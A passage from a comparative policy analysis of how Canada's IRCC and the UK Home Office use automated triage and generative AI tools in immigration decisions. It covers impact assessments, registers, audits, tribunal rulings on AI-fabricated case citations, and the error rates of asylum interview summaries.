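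### Seven assessments and no finding of non-compliance

That score comes from a written answer to Matthew Green, a member of Parliament who had asked every department about its algorithmic impact assessments. IRCC's *Inquiry of Ministry* (2023) lists seven, published between August 2021 and September 2023. All seven systems were at impact level II, and four used AI. IRCC said that nobody had found the department or any employee in breach of the Directive, and that it had published more assessments than any other department.

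The answer bears the same date as the committee meeting on the audit, less than seven weeks after Hogan's office reported that IRCC had not checked how its tool was affecting waiting times. Both statements can be correct, because the auditors did not formally find a breach of the Directive. But the Directive tells departments to monitor the results of every system, so the lack of monitoring is hard to see as full compliance. An accurate "no" to Green's question shows only that nobody with authority had found a breach, and applicants have no way to ask for such a finding.

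A smaller concern is that the tool for couples in Canada started in April 2021, but IRCC did not publish its assessment until August 5. The department may well have completed the questionnaire before launch, as the Directive requires, but couples whose files went through the tool in its first months could not read the assessment.

The Immigration and Refugee Board separately told Green that it had conducted no assessments and had not bought any AI or automated decision-making services between March 2019 and September 2023. That may change, because the Board has plans for technology-assisted triage of refugee claims.

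### Counting the assessments

IRCC keeps a public list of the tools it uses on immigration applications, with the status of each tool's assessment. In June 2026 the list had 20 entries. The table groups them by status, with the reasons IRCC gives.

| Assessment | Entries | Tools | IRCC's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 12 | Eight tools that approve part or all of an application, and four triage tools | The triage tools belong to systems that also approve |
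| Not required | 1 | Electronic travel authorization | IRCC built it before assessments became mandatory |
| Not required | 4 | Triage of study permits, visitor visas requested inside Canada, returning farm workers from Mexico, and work permits under the Global Skills Strategy | The tools do not make or recommend a decision |
| In progress | 1 | Chinook | None, but IRCC notes that the tool does not triage or recommend |
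| No status shown | 2 | Triage of work permit extensions, and the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool | None |

The twelve completed entries appear to rest on about eight assessments, because one assessment often covers both the software that approves routine files and the software that sorts the others. The list gives no status for two entries, but IRCC told Parliament in 2023 that it had published assessments covering both. Counting those two, 14 of the 20 tools have an assessment.

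Most visitors who do not need a visa must get an electronic travel authorization before flying to Canada. The software for these authorizations approves eligibility and admissibility and makes the final decision on some applications, so it is among the most fully automated tools on the list. Only the temporary program for Ukrainians worked in a similar way, and IRCC assessed that one. The travel authorization software is exempt from assessment because of its age, but it would lose the exemption if IRCC significantly changed it.

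IRCC has published no assessments of the four triage tools because, in its view, a tool needs one only if it makes or recommends a decision about a client. The Directive is broader and covers technology that "assists" the judgment of a decision-maker. IRCC can reasonably reply that these four tools use only rules that officers wrote, while the government's guidance gives sorting by "machine-defined criteria" as its example. A rule that sends certain study permit files to certain officers may only match each application to someone who knows the region. But the public cannot tell whether that is all it does, because IRCC publishes neither the rules nor an assessment of them.

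By IRCC's own test, Chinook should not need an assessment, but the department began one after recommendations in two reports from the House of Commons immigration committee. In a February 2024 briefing, IRCC still gave the expected completion date as fall 2023, and more than two years later the list showed the work as in progress. The department was moving Chinook from Excel to the cloud, which may have delayed the assessment. Until the assessment is finished, applicants have to rely on court evidence and released records for details of how the tool works.

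In February 2026, a briefing note for the minister claimed that IRCC conducts assessments for "all automated systems that support officer decision-making". The claim is defensible for the travel authorization, which replaces officers on some files instead of supporting them, and for the triage tools if sorting does not count as support. It is much harder to defend for Chinook, which is meant to help officers decide and still had no published assessment.

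### Tools missing from the list

The list is also out of date. The Government of Canada's Open Government Portal has an assessment, released in November 2025, of a model that helps with eligibility for study permit extensions. IRCC's list still did not include it in June 2026. A student who checked the list would find only a triage tool for study permits, marked as needing no assessment, and might conclude that no software had judged her eligibility.

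The list also omits the Administrative Activities Support Tool, which matches fingerprints and medical results to applications. IRCC published an assessment of the tool in March 2025 and says it only recommends matches to employees. A wrong match could still delay a file or attach a stranger's medical result to it. The portal also has assessments of passport software, including facial recognition, but the list reasonably leaves these out because it covers immigration applications.

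These later assessments and the seven reported in 2023 bring IRCC's total to at least 13. The department's claim to lead the government is fair. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of Canada's published assessments concerned IRCC systems. But the comparison makes IRCC look better than it should, because few departments make as many decisions about individuals and most have published little.

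### The federal AI register

The government launched a register of its AI systems on November 28, 2025. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the register covers 42 institutions. Entries give each system's purpose, its current or intended use, and whether the government built or bought it. The register omits AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers.

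Before the Government of Canada published its register of AI systems, researchers had built their own, Tracking Automated Governance, which listed 303 uses of AI in Canadian government agencies by April 2024 (Western News, 2024). The official register is larger, with more than 400 systems, but a determined researcher could have found most of what it contains. The government describes it as a "minimum viable product" assembled from impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to Parliament and similar records. A tool absent from those sources could easily be missing from the register. The Secretariat promised public consultations in 2026 and regular updates after that.

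The register covers only AI, which matters for immigration. All five tools that IRCC marks as not needing an assessment run on rules written by officers, and IRCC denies that Chinook is AI. If the register follows IRCC's view of what AI is, these tools could have neither an assessment nor an entry. The law professor Teresa Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that France keeps an inventory of public sector algorithms and Britain a register of "algorithmic tools", terms broad enough to include a set of fixed rules.

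Even a complete register would not have revealed what happened to Haitian couples, because a register describes systems and the auditors found the problem in the results. For each tool, IRCC could publish the share of applicants from each country whom it approves automatically and the average wait in each queue. Those figures would not reveal the rules, so IRCC would have much less reason to worry about helping fraudsters.

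### What an audit can and cannot do for an applicant

Suppose a Haitian woman in Montreal applied through her husband in 2022 and waited 18 months. She could ask a court to order a decision, or challenge a refusal if one came. Her file would show a long delay and perhaps an officer's note, but not that the software had sent nearly all applicants from Haiti the same way. The auditors could see this pattern because they had IRCC's data and did not first have to prove that a document was relevant to one person's complaint. They also asked IRCC to confirm that it had provided all the known information they had requested.

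Hogan's office asked whether the tool was doing what IRCC had built it to do, whereas a judge in a case like *Mehrara* examines whether one officer's reasons make sense. The office could criticize the department without finding that any single decision was unlawful.

The audit did not directly help the woman in Montreal. The Auditor General cannot reopen a file, order IRCC to move staff or compensate anyone for delays, and applicants cannot enforce a recommendation even when the department has agreed to it. The report also came out ten months after the period it covered, and by then many of the couples concerned had received decisions.

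The audit also did not settle whether automated sorting leads to more refusals, because the auditors measured waiting times and did not compare refusal rates between the two groups. A longer wait for permanent residence is a real harm if one partner cannot work or travel in the meantime. But a couple would have lost far more if an officer refused them when the software would have approved them had they come from another country. The published figures cannot show whether that happened.

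The woman could still use the audit as evidence. Applicants in the Chinook cases lost partly because they had only suspicions about the software, while she could cite an official finding about her nationality and the tool that sorted her file. The government would reply that Haitian files may be more complex, as the auditors acknowledged. She would also have to link the sorting to an error or an unreasonable delay in her case.

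### The lawyers' monitoring group

In October 2025 immigration lawyers launched AI Monitor for Immigration in Canada and Internationally (AIMICI), a nonprofit to monitor these systems between audits. Canadian Lawyer profiled it in February 2026. Its founders include Will Tao, the expert in *Mehrara*, and Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed. The two began comparing notes after the government's affidavit about Chinook in 2021. The group has produced reports for courts and the Treasury Board Secretariat. IRCC told its founders that their feedback was crucial to the department's AI strategy.

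Tao describes immigration as a "high volume, low rights environment". IRCC had 2.1 million pending applications at the end of 2025, and the people who filed them have less legal protection than citizens. Moayyed thinks this makes immigration a testing ground for tools that the government will later use on Canadians, and doubts that the public would accept the same experiments from the tax agency.

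Another founder, Karina Juma, considers the AI strategy a good start but says it does not address how much a tool influences the officer. That is also the hardest question for the group to answer because, unlike the Auditor General, it cannot demand data, and the department can withhold material from the access-to-information requests the founders have relied on. The founders also represent people whom IRCC has refused, so they know more about bad decisions than ordinary ones.

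According to CBA National, the Canadian Bar Association's immigration lawyers want the case notes that IRCC releases to state which automated tools it used on a file, the triage result, and every interaction with a processing tool. The woman in Montreal would then know how the software had sorted her application. Lawyers could also pool many clients' notes and look for patterns by nationality themselves, although people who hire lawyers are not a representative sample of all applicants.

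## The United Kingdom: rules for parties and the Home Office's sorting tools

Lawyers who bring immigration cases to Britain's Upper Tribunal must sign a statement that every ruling they cite exists and supports their point, but they do not have to declare that they used AI. The Home Office, the department that decides visa and asylum applications, uses generative AI to summarize asylum interviews without telling the people interviewed.

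### The *Ayinde* ruling

The duty to vouch for authorities grew out of a housing dispute between Frederick Ayinde and Haringey, a London council. His lawyers' court papers cited five rulings that did not exist, which his solicitors called "minor citation errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the judge could not establish whether AI had invented them. The judge still referred the lawyers to their regulators and made them pay wasted costs, which are legal expenses charged to lawyers because of their own conduct.

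Two senior judges returned to the matter on June 6, 2025, in the High Court's *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), heard together with a claim against Qatar National Bank. In the bank case, the client had used AI for legal research and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Eighteen of the 45 rulings cited in that claim did not exist.

The judges wrote that free chatbots "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". Ayinde's barrister argued that her legal principles were sound and supported by other cases, and compared the fake citations to the wrong label on a tin of the right product. The judges thought this missed the point, since she could have checked the cases on a free government website.

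The judges in *Ayinde* did not begin contempt proceedings against either lawyer. According to New Law Journal (2025), they listed the sanctions that courts can use, from costs orders to striking out a case, and told heads of barristers' chambers and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI. The judges enforced lawyers' existing duty not to mislead the court, but did not create a duty to disclose AI use.

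### False authorities in the Upper Tribunal

The Upper Tribunal's Immigration and Asylum Chamber hears appeals on points of law from the First-tier Tribunal, where most refused asylum seekers first appeal, and conducts judicial review of many immigration decisions. In *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025), two months after *Ayinde*, it applied that ruling to a barrister, Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, who had relied on a non-existent case called *Y (China)*. The judges warned that chatbots can fabricate whole judgments. They referred Rahman to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, but found too little to justify contempt proceedings or a referral to the police, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Barrister referred to Bar Standards Board for using false AI-derived precedent*.

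The Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-003373 & UI-2025-003374* concerned two sisters from Honduras who had lost their asylum appeals. A First-tier Tribunal judge had already given them permission to appeal further when the Upper Tribunal examined the authorities cited in their case. Their barrister, a different man also named Rahman, could not properly explain his citations. Legal Cheek's *Judge finds barrister relied on ‘entirely fictitious’ AI-generated cases* reports that the Upper Tribunal judge concluded he had used generative AI to write the grounds of appeal and had "attempted to hide that fact from me".

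The tribunal saw a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025, despite the publicity around *Ayinde*. Its judges pointed out that because they know immigration law well, they look up unfamiliar case names, which takes time away from other people's cases.

### A signed statement about every authority

In November 2025 the Upper Tribunal announced in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" is the anonymous appellant's initials, that it had changed its claim form for judicial review. A legal representative must now sign a statement of truth confirming that every authority cited in the form and the attached documents exists, can be found with the citation given, and supports the proposition of law for which it is cited. A lawyer who signs the statement but has cited false authorities should ordinarily expect to be referred to a regulator.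 The tribunal planned similar changes to its other forms and directions.

The last confirmation goes further than Ontario's certificate, which covers only whether an authority is authentic. It would have caught the error that was hardest to detect in Canada's *Hussein* case, the citation of a real ruling for an invented legal test.

The duty is therefore to verify, not to declare the use of AI. The form has no question about AI, and the tribunal asked lawyers about it only after finding something wrong. One of them, Tahir Mohammed, had cited an asylum ruling called *Horleston* with the reference for an equal pay case. Ordered to say whether he had used a chatbot, he replied "unequivocally" that he had not. He later searched his browsing history, found no other explanation, and told the judges that he might have accidentally clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search. When the judges tried Google's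 AI themselves, it named several different panels of judges that had supposedly decided *Horleston*.

Mohammed's case is a good argument for the British approach. A lawyer who does not realize that he has used AI will sincerely declare nothing, but looking up the cited case would have exposed the error whatever its origin. The tribunal reasoned the same way in the second case it decided that day, which concerned Fiza Munir, a Pakistani graduate. It said it was "neither here nor there" whether "a hapless trainee" or ChatGPT had inserted the errors.

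Munir's case also shows a weakness in relying on signatures. Four authorities in her grounds had the wrong citations or did not support the argument. Her solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, blamed a junior colleague, who turned out to be his brother, and said that another member of staff had completed the claim form and signed it in his name. The tribunal referred Rasheed to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. A statement of truth works only if the person named in it has read it, and a careless firm could still let someone else sign the new form.

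The tribunal warned mainly against "non-specialist" AI and called legal AI programs a step forward for properly trained professionals. That distinction is a little too reassuring, because the tool that generated fake cases in *Hussein* was made for immigration lawyers.

It also told lawyers that uploading a client's documents to a tool such as ChatGPT breaches confidentiality. Mohammed had pasted in Home Office decision letters to have them summarized for clients. Documents entered this way do not appear on the open web, though the ruling seems to suggest they do. But the company may keep them, which is reason enough for a refugee's lawyer not to enter them.

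### What the statement leaves out

The requirement, as the tribunal described it, applies to legal representatives, not to people who write their own grounds. It also covers law but not evidence. In 2026 the First-tier Tribunal considered a witness's letter that ChatGPT had translated. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, discusses the case in terms of how much weight such a letter deserves and what lawyers should check before filing it. Canada's refugee tribunal has rules on AI translation that require disclosure and a human translator's declaration.

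Only the person challenging a decision files the claim form, so the Home Office does not sign this statement. Its lawyers owe the tribunal the same professional duties as other lawyers, and amended versions of other forms might also bind them. Those professional duties do not apply to the officials who write refusal letters.

The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* describes the asylum claim of a Moroccan woman who feared that her husband would kill her. The Home Office refused the claim, citing a July 2021 policy note that supposedly showed Morocco could protect women like her. The judge found that the note did not exist. AI is a plausible cause, but an official could also have misdated a real document or copied a mistake from another letter. If the woman's lawyer had made up a court ruling in a judicial review claim, the tribunal would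 have expected to refer the lawyer to a regulator. No comparable rule requires officials to vouch for the country evidence in a refusal.

A barrister's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases of AI-invented material on October 28, 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The total covers all areas of law and depends on judges noticing and publishing the errors, so it cannot show whether the new statement is working.

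### The visa streaming tool and its end in August 2020

The Home Office used software to sort visa applications well before it had generative AI. Its streaming tool, in use from 2015, rated applications to visit, work or study as green, amber or red. These ratings roughly matched the low, medium and high complexity ratings in Canada's visitor visa system. Officers made the final decisions, but they examined red applications more closely and more sceptically, and these took longer to decide and were refused more often.

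The colour depended partly on nationality, and the Home Office kept a confidential list of nationalities that counted against applicants. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool by judicial review with the help of Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology. They argued that the tool discriminated on grounds of race, which in British equality law includes nationality. They also described a feedback loop in which many refusals of people from one country made that country look riskier, so the tool marked more of its citizens red, and officers who expected problems refused more of them.

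The Home Office had some defence, because equality law allows ministers to authorize certain differences of treatment by nationality in immigration, and a country's record of visa breaches has some bearing on whether a visitor will go home. But such an authorization does not justify a risk score that partly measures the department's own past suspicion.

In August 2020, shortly before the hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. It did not accept that it had discriminated. It undertook to leave nationality out of the interim process. That process could still consider features such as previous travel, which can indicate nationality.

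The withdrawal gave the campaigners what they wanted, but no judge decided whether the tool was lawful, so the case set no precedent. It is still a better result than anyone has achieved against Canada's sorting software. One reason is that the charity challenged the system itself, while the Canadian applicants challenged individual refusals, and judges repeatedly focused on the reasons in each applicant's file.

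### IPIC and immigration enforcement

A later tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), covers people already in the country. It searches the Home Office's records and recommends which cases officials should take up, including cases for removal. The Home Office describes it as a rules-based system and says that a caseworker reviews each recommendation.

Much of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained manuals and other documents through freedom of information requests and published its findings in 2024. They show that the tool uses sensitive data, including ethnicity, criminal convictions and markers of poor health or vulnerability. Officials must record a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

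A busy official can agree with the software in a click but must write something to disagree, so the design favours agreement even if every official is conscientious. Because an official who follows the software need not record why, the record will also be thinnest where the person affected most needs it.

People cannot appeal being placed higher on an enforcement list. They learn of it, if at all, when the Home Office detains them or starts to remove them, and by then the dispute is about the detention or removal. This makes it hard to question whether the list was fair. People applying to visit Canada face a similar difficulty when their applications go to the slower queue.

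### AI in asylum decisions

The Home Office's newest tools are its most similar to the generated summaries that IRCC lists among its uses of AI. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses transcripts of asylum interviews, which can be 50 pages or longer. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in a country by finding and summarizing the department's policy notes. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o model through a Microsoft service, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions.

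The Home Office tested both tools on real cases in 2024, comparing caseworkers who had a tool with others who did not. It published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
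| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Accuracy | Reviewers removed 9% of summaries as inaccurate or incomplete | Users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of queries |
| Users who would continue with it | 65% | 54% |

The saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. According to the evaluation, however, staff reported their own times and the participating offices were not representative.

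The Home Office's evidence on the quality of decisions is much weaker. It sampled decisions from both groups, found that a similar share passed its normal quality check, and concluded that the tools did no harm. But specialists had read every interview summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were bad. The comparison therefore shows only that accurate summaries did not noticeably harm decisions, and it cannot show what happens when a caseworker relies on a bad one.

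Some of the figures also come from a small survey, which only 26 people answered after the first phase of the summary pilot. The Home Office discarded the six replies from the second phase. If the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries comes from this survey, it reflects about six people. The pilots were too small to test fully for different outcomes between groups of applicants.

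Suppose page 38 of a woman's interview transcript records that police detained her brother, and the summary leaves this out. As a safeguard, the Home Office does not allow caseworkers to decide from the summary alone, and they still have the transcript. But the pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Caseworkers had to search the transcript to check a point in the summary, and would find the missing detention only by reading the whole transcript, which reduces the time the tool can save.

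### Checks after the rollout

The policy search tool went to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. Open Rights Group says the summary tool was fully rolled out in April 2026, although a minister told Parliament on April 28 that it was "not yet fully operational".

The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries between April and July 2026. In the initial review, 22% failed. A second stage covered 56 summaries, of which 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group could not establish exactly what counts as a failure. It might be leaving out a threat to someone's life or getting a date wrong, so these rates may not measure the same thing as the 9% in the pilot.

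Even so, the lower figure is well above 9%, and nobody now removes the faulty summaries before caseworkers see them. The 203 were about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases in that period. If 15% of all those cases had a faulty summary, that would be more than 10,000 cases. The sample may not be typical, and caseworkers may have caught many of the errors, but the Home Office has published nothing that settles either point.

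The policy search tool gets less attention. In April 2026, a minister told Parliament that specialists were continuing to test it after the rollout. In August, another minister, who is responsible for asylum, confirmed that testing had ended.

Open Rights Group also disputes that the tools have made the system faster. By its analysis, the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial asylum decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Staffing, policy changes and the mix of cases could all explain this, so the tools may not be the cause. Still, the figures show that saving 23 minutes on a transcript does not necessarily shorten the wait for a decision.

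### What claimants and the public can find out

The Home Office does not tell asylum claimants when AI has summarized their interview. In a written answer published as Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that the Home Office does not give claimants details of its processes or tools and that AI had not changed this. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary, which may contain new errors.

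The government has a public register for such software. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must describe algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Each record begins with a short plain-language summary, followed by details of the tool's owner, purpose, model and data, how staff use its output, and the risks and impact assessments the department has considered. Departments may withhold some details, for instance on security grounds.

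Neither asylum tool has a record. A summary of the claimant's evidence surely influences the decision, although the Home Office could say that the tools only help caseworkers find information. If there were a record, a claimant's lawyer would at least know to ask for the summary of her interview, though the record would not show what the summary contained.

Other documents are hard to get. The Home Office has released its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out, and Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the Home Office declined to release the equality assessment of the summary tool. It also withholds the prompt, the standing instructions on what the model should include. Officials often cite national security when they refuse information about immigration AI, according to Open Rights Group's *New report*, though the group has an obvious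 interest in stressing the secrecy.

### Was there a published assessment before use?

The UK did better on this point than its rules suggest. The Home Office published its evaluation on April 29, 2025, before fully rolling out either tool, and included an unflattering error rate. By contrast, a Canadian department can publish an algorithmic impact assessment without disclosing how often its software is wrong.

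No rule like Canada's Directive required the Home Office to publish an impact assessment before the pilots. The evaluation appeared afterwards, so claimants whose cases were in the pilots could not have read it, just as applicants in IRCC's first visitor visa pilots had no published assessment. The Home Office also chose what to release, publishing the time savings and the error rate but not the equality assessment, which addresses whether the tool works worse for some groups. Canada's duty is firmer, although IRCC has used Chinook since 2019 without completing an assessment.

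### Where the challenges stand at the end of 2026

The main legal case against the asylum tools so far is Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written by three barristers. It concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools may breach its duties on procedural fairness, data protection and equality. One of its arguments is that claimants cannot use their right to correct inaccurate personal data if they never see the summary. This argument is strong because it does not depend on proving that the summary changed the outcome. However, a campaign group commissioned the opinion, and no judge has tested it.

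Electronic Immigration Network reports the group's view that the opinion opens the way for claimants to sue. No claim is known to have reached a court by the end of 2026, and no court is known to have ruled on IPIC. A claimant would face some of the same difficulties as the Canadian applicants in the Chinook cases, starting with showing what the software did. A refused asylum seeker who can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal may also have little reason to challenge the summary, since the judge can hear the evidence and reconsider the claim.

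An inspection may come sooner. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who examines the Home Office's work, asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while choosing topics for next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector would not confirm plans for an inspection, but pointed to an earlier finding that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied". The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make every asylum decision and that it had already committed to publishing updated evaluations.

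## The two sets of disclosure duties compared

The gap between what parties and officials must disclose is narrower in Canada than in Britain, because Canada's government has firmer written duties. The table compares the duties of a party at the IRB, a party in the Federal Court, and a department that runs an automated system. The last column lists the duties under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making at impact level II, IRCC's rating for its visa and permit systems.

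| | Party at the IRB | Party in the Federal Court | Department with an automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Claimants, sponsors, their lawyers, and the minister when appearing | The same people, for documents they prepare for the case | The department, through an assistant deputy minister |
| Trigger | AI created or materially changed content, or helped with translation or transcription | Generative AI directly supplied content | Software assists or replaces an officer's judgment, with or without AI |
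| What they must say | A set sentence that names the person who verified the content | That AI generated content, in all or part of the document | An impact assessment, a general notice, and an explanation with each refusal |
| When | On filing | On filing, in the first paragraph | Before launch, then after a refusal |
| To whom | The tribunal and the other side | The court and the other side | The public, then the refused applicant |
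| Who checks | The named person, then the member and the other side | The signer, then the judge and the other side | The department, an outside reviewer and sometimes the Auditor General |
| Breach | The IRB may act, at its discretion | Costs, removal or dismissal, and possibly contempt proceedings | Whatever the Treasury Board considers appropriate |
| What the other side can do | Dispute the document or ask the member to question the party | Look up the authorities and ask for costs | Challenge the refusal or request records, but not complain of a breach |

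On paper, the department has more duties than a sponsor's lawyer. A lawyer who drafts with a chatbot does not have to test it for bias, hire an outside expert or publish an assessment. The department's duties also extend beyond AI to fixed rules written by officers.

A declaration concerns one document, while most of what a department publishes concerns a whole system. The minister's lawyer can learn from a sponsor's declaration that AI helped write that document. An impact assessment lets a sponsor know that software sorts applications like hers, but not what it did with hers. Of the government's disclosures, only the explanation that comes with a refusal is about the individual file. The Canadian Bar Association's immigration lawyers are still asking IRCC to put the triage result in its case notes, so applicants apparently cannot count on getting it.

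The bigger difference is who enforces the duties. The judge in *Hussein* noticed that cases were missing, asked about them and made the lawyer pay. The 2023 text of the Directive leaves the response to a breach to the Treasury Board, a committee of the same government, and applicants have no part in that process.

The Directive also requires departments to document automated decisions and keep the data that a system uses and generates traceable. If IRCC had treated Chinook as covered, it would have had to reconcile that duty with deleting the tool's output every day. Deletion is not automatically a breach, because the Directive lets departments dispose of data under their general records rules. The Directive further requires the government to keep the right to test a supplier's software when a court case calls for it, but it does not give the applicant in that case the same right.

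### One sponsorship file under both sets of rules

Suppose that Joy, a Canadian citizen, sponsors her husband, Emmanuel, who lives in Ghana. She applies to IRCC in early 2026 and asks a chatbot to write the letter about how they met. The IRB's notice does not require her to declare that she used a chatbot, because it does not cover papers sent to IRCC, but she is responsible if the letter is untrue.

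At this stage, IRCC must already have told the public about its software. According to the Government of Canada's portal, it published the assessment for the overseas spouse tools on May 30, 2024, the same day it announced them. The Government of Canada's current list, *Uses of technology across the department*, has two entries for this program, both with completed assessments. One is for software that approves the eligibility of routine applicants and sponsors, and the other is for software that assigns files to officers.

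Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced analytics to speed up processing of overseas family class* (2024) describes two tools used in sequence. The first assesses the sponsor and approves routine cases. The second assesses the spouse. If it approves the spouse's eligibility, an officer only has to decide whether the spouse is admissible and make the final decision. Both tools combine rules written by officers with rules that machine learning derived from old files, and neither refuses anyone or recommends refusal.

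In this example, the first tool approves Joy as a sponsor, but the second does not approve Emmanuel, so his file goes to an officer for a full review. IRCC does not have to tell either of them this at this point, because the Directive requires an individual explanation only with a refusal.

In October 2026 the officer refuses Emmanuel, doubting that the marriage is genuine. Since May, IRCC has sent the officer's decision note with most permanent residence refusals, so the couple should receive one. Under the Directive they should also learn what role the software played and what it produced. On a plain reading, this means IRCC should tell them that one tool approved Joy and the other left the decision on Emmanuel's eligibility to an officer.

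The officer may also have used generative AI. If it summarized the couple's evidence, the Directive applies, because the Government of Canada's guide lists summaries that help an officer judge eligibility as an example of a covered use. If it only helped to word the letter, it is less clear whether the Directive applies, because the guide excludes "drafting documents" when the task does not affect anyone's rights or interests. IRCC could argue that polishing a letter is such a task, but that argument is weak for a refusal letter, which the applicant relies on to decide whether to appeal and on what grounds. In its AI strategy, IRCC promises to label AI output, but this would help Joy only if the label appeared in the letter.

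Joy can appeal to the Immigration Appeal Division under section 63 of the immigration statute. The minister, represented by a border agency officer, has 60 days to send the appeal record, which contains the refusal and the sponsorship file, including Joy's letter. So the record may include two undeclared AI-written texts, one from each side.

If the IRB's notice covers only documents written for the tribunal, neither letter needs an AI disclosure. If it covers every document filed there, IRCC's letter needs one. Joy would be in a worse position, because her letter reports her own experience and the IRB forbids parties to use AI to write evidence. She could point out that she wrote to IRCC, not the tribunal, and that the minister filed the letter. The IRB has not published an answer. Joy's safest course would be to tell the tribunal how she wrote the letter and file a new statement in her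 own words.

She then has 60 days to send her documents. Her lawyer may draft the legal argument with AI, but must declare the AI use and name the person who verified the argument. Joy and Emmanuel must write their own statements. If they file Twi messages that a phone app translated into English, they must disclose the app and include a human translator's declaration. They must not use AI to restore the cropped edge of a screenshot, even if they disclose it.

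The minister's representative has the same duties for any argument written with AI. But the sorting software added no text to the argument, so the representative has nothing to declare about it. Joy can ask the member to question the representative, who could reply that the notice concerns AI-generated material, not how files are handled. She could also make an access-to-information request, though the answer may arrive after her hearing.

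The member who decides the appeal makes no declaration because the IRB's internal rules keep AI out of members' decisions, and Joy has to trust that the member followed them.

If Joy loses, she has 15 days to ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge the ruling. Any AI-written argument that she or the minister files there needs a declaration in its first paragraph, but the tribunal record doesn't need one.

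Joy is better off than most refused applicants because the member can hear new evidence and look at the marriage again. A mistake in the sorting would still have kept the couple apart for months, but it doesn't have to decide the appeal. A student from Kumasi whom IRCC refused would have no such hearing, so they would need the missing information more.

### Karas: a person is responsible on both sides

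Sergio Karas, the immigration lawyer who expects *Hussein* to become the leading case on lawyers' use of AI, sees the two lines of rulings as parts of one "coherent framework". He argues that the courts are applying old principles to new tools, so AI may help an officer or a lawyer, but a person must answer for the result. Karas and Asadi make the same point about Chinook, which they would call a decision support tool rather than an automated decision-maker.

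The principle explains the main results. The lawyer in *Hussein* could not pass the blame to his research tool, and the officer in *Mehrara* still had to deal with the applicant's study plan, whatever the spreadsheet had displayed. Karas adds that automation makes it more important for an officer to show real engagement with the evidence.

But responsibility alone cannot justify the Federal Court's declaration, because lawyers were already responsible for everything they filed. The court defends the declaration by saying that readers who know AI was used can check the text. The same reasoning applies to a refusal that an officer wrote using an AI-generated summary. If it justifies the duty on parties, the government should also give notice in individual cases; otherwise, parties should be free of the duty.

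Karas also writes that AI "does not decide". That is true of refusals, but when Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada announced the spouse tools, it said that the second tool "can decide that the principal applicant is eligible" and that officers can overturn its decision. The department presents this as a benefit, and it is one for couples whose files the tool approves. But even if every officer had handled every file properly, the Haitian couples in the Auditor General's report might still have waited longer than others. A rule based on finding the responsible person in each case cannot reveal that kind of disparity.

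Karas accepts that there is a transparency problem and expects the conflict between efficiency and transparency to become the central issue in future litigation. This is a large concession, because even if an officer is fully responsible in law, nobody can hold the officer to that responsibility without knowing what happened to the file.

### Tao: rules about process, written into the statute

Will Tao's thesis starts from the problem that Karas concedes. To solve it, Tao calls for transparency, accountability and rules that exist before a decision is made. He wants protections in the immigration statute, along with a procedural code to help officials get decisions right the first time.

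The statute does little on this subject. Section 186.1 lets IRCC automate decisions, but as the Canadian Bar Association noted in a submission, Parliament has not amended the Act to govern AI. The conditions on automation are set out in policies that the government can change on its own.

Joy's case shows what a statutory duty could add. If the Act required every refusal to state which tools sorted the file and what the result was, a letter that left this out would break the law on its face. Her lawyer could raise the omission without first proving that the software had caused an error. Nearly every Chinook challenge failed at that step. A judge might still uphold the refusal if the omission made no difference, but IRCC would have to explain it.

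Too much disclosure has drawbacks, as IRCC says when it withholds its triage rules. Tao questions whether full transparency is desirable and suggests that alternatives to technical transparency may reveal more about the process. For most applicants, a sentence saying that an officer worked from a generated summary, with the summary attached, would be more useful than a model's source code, which few could use.

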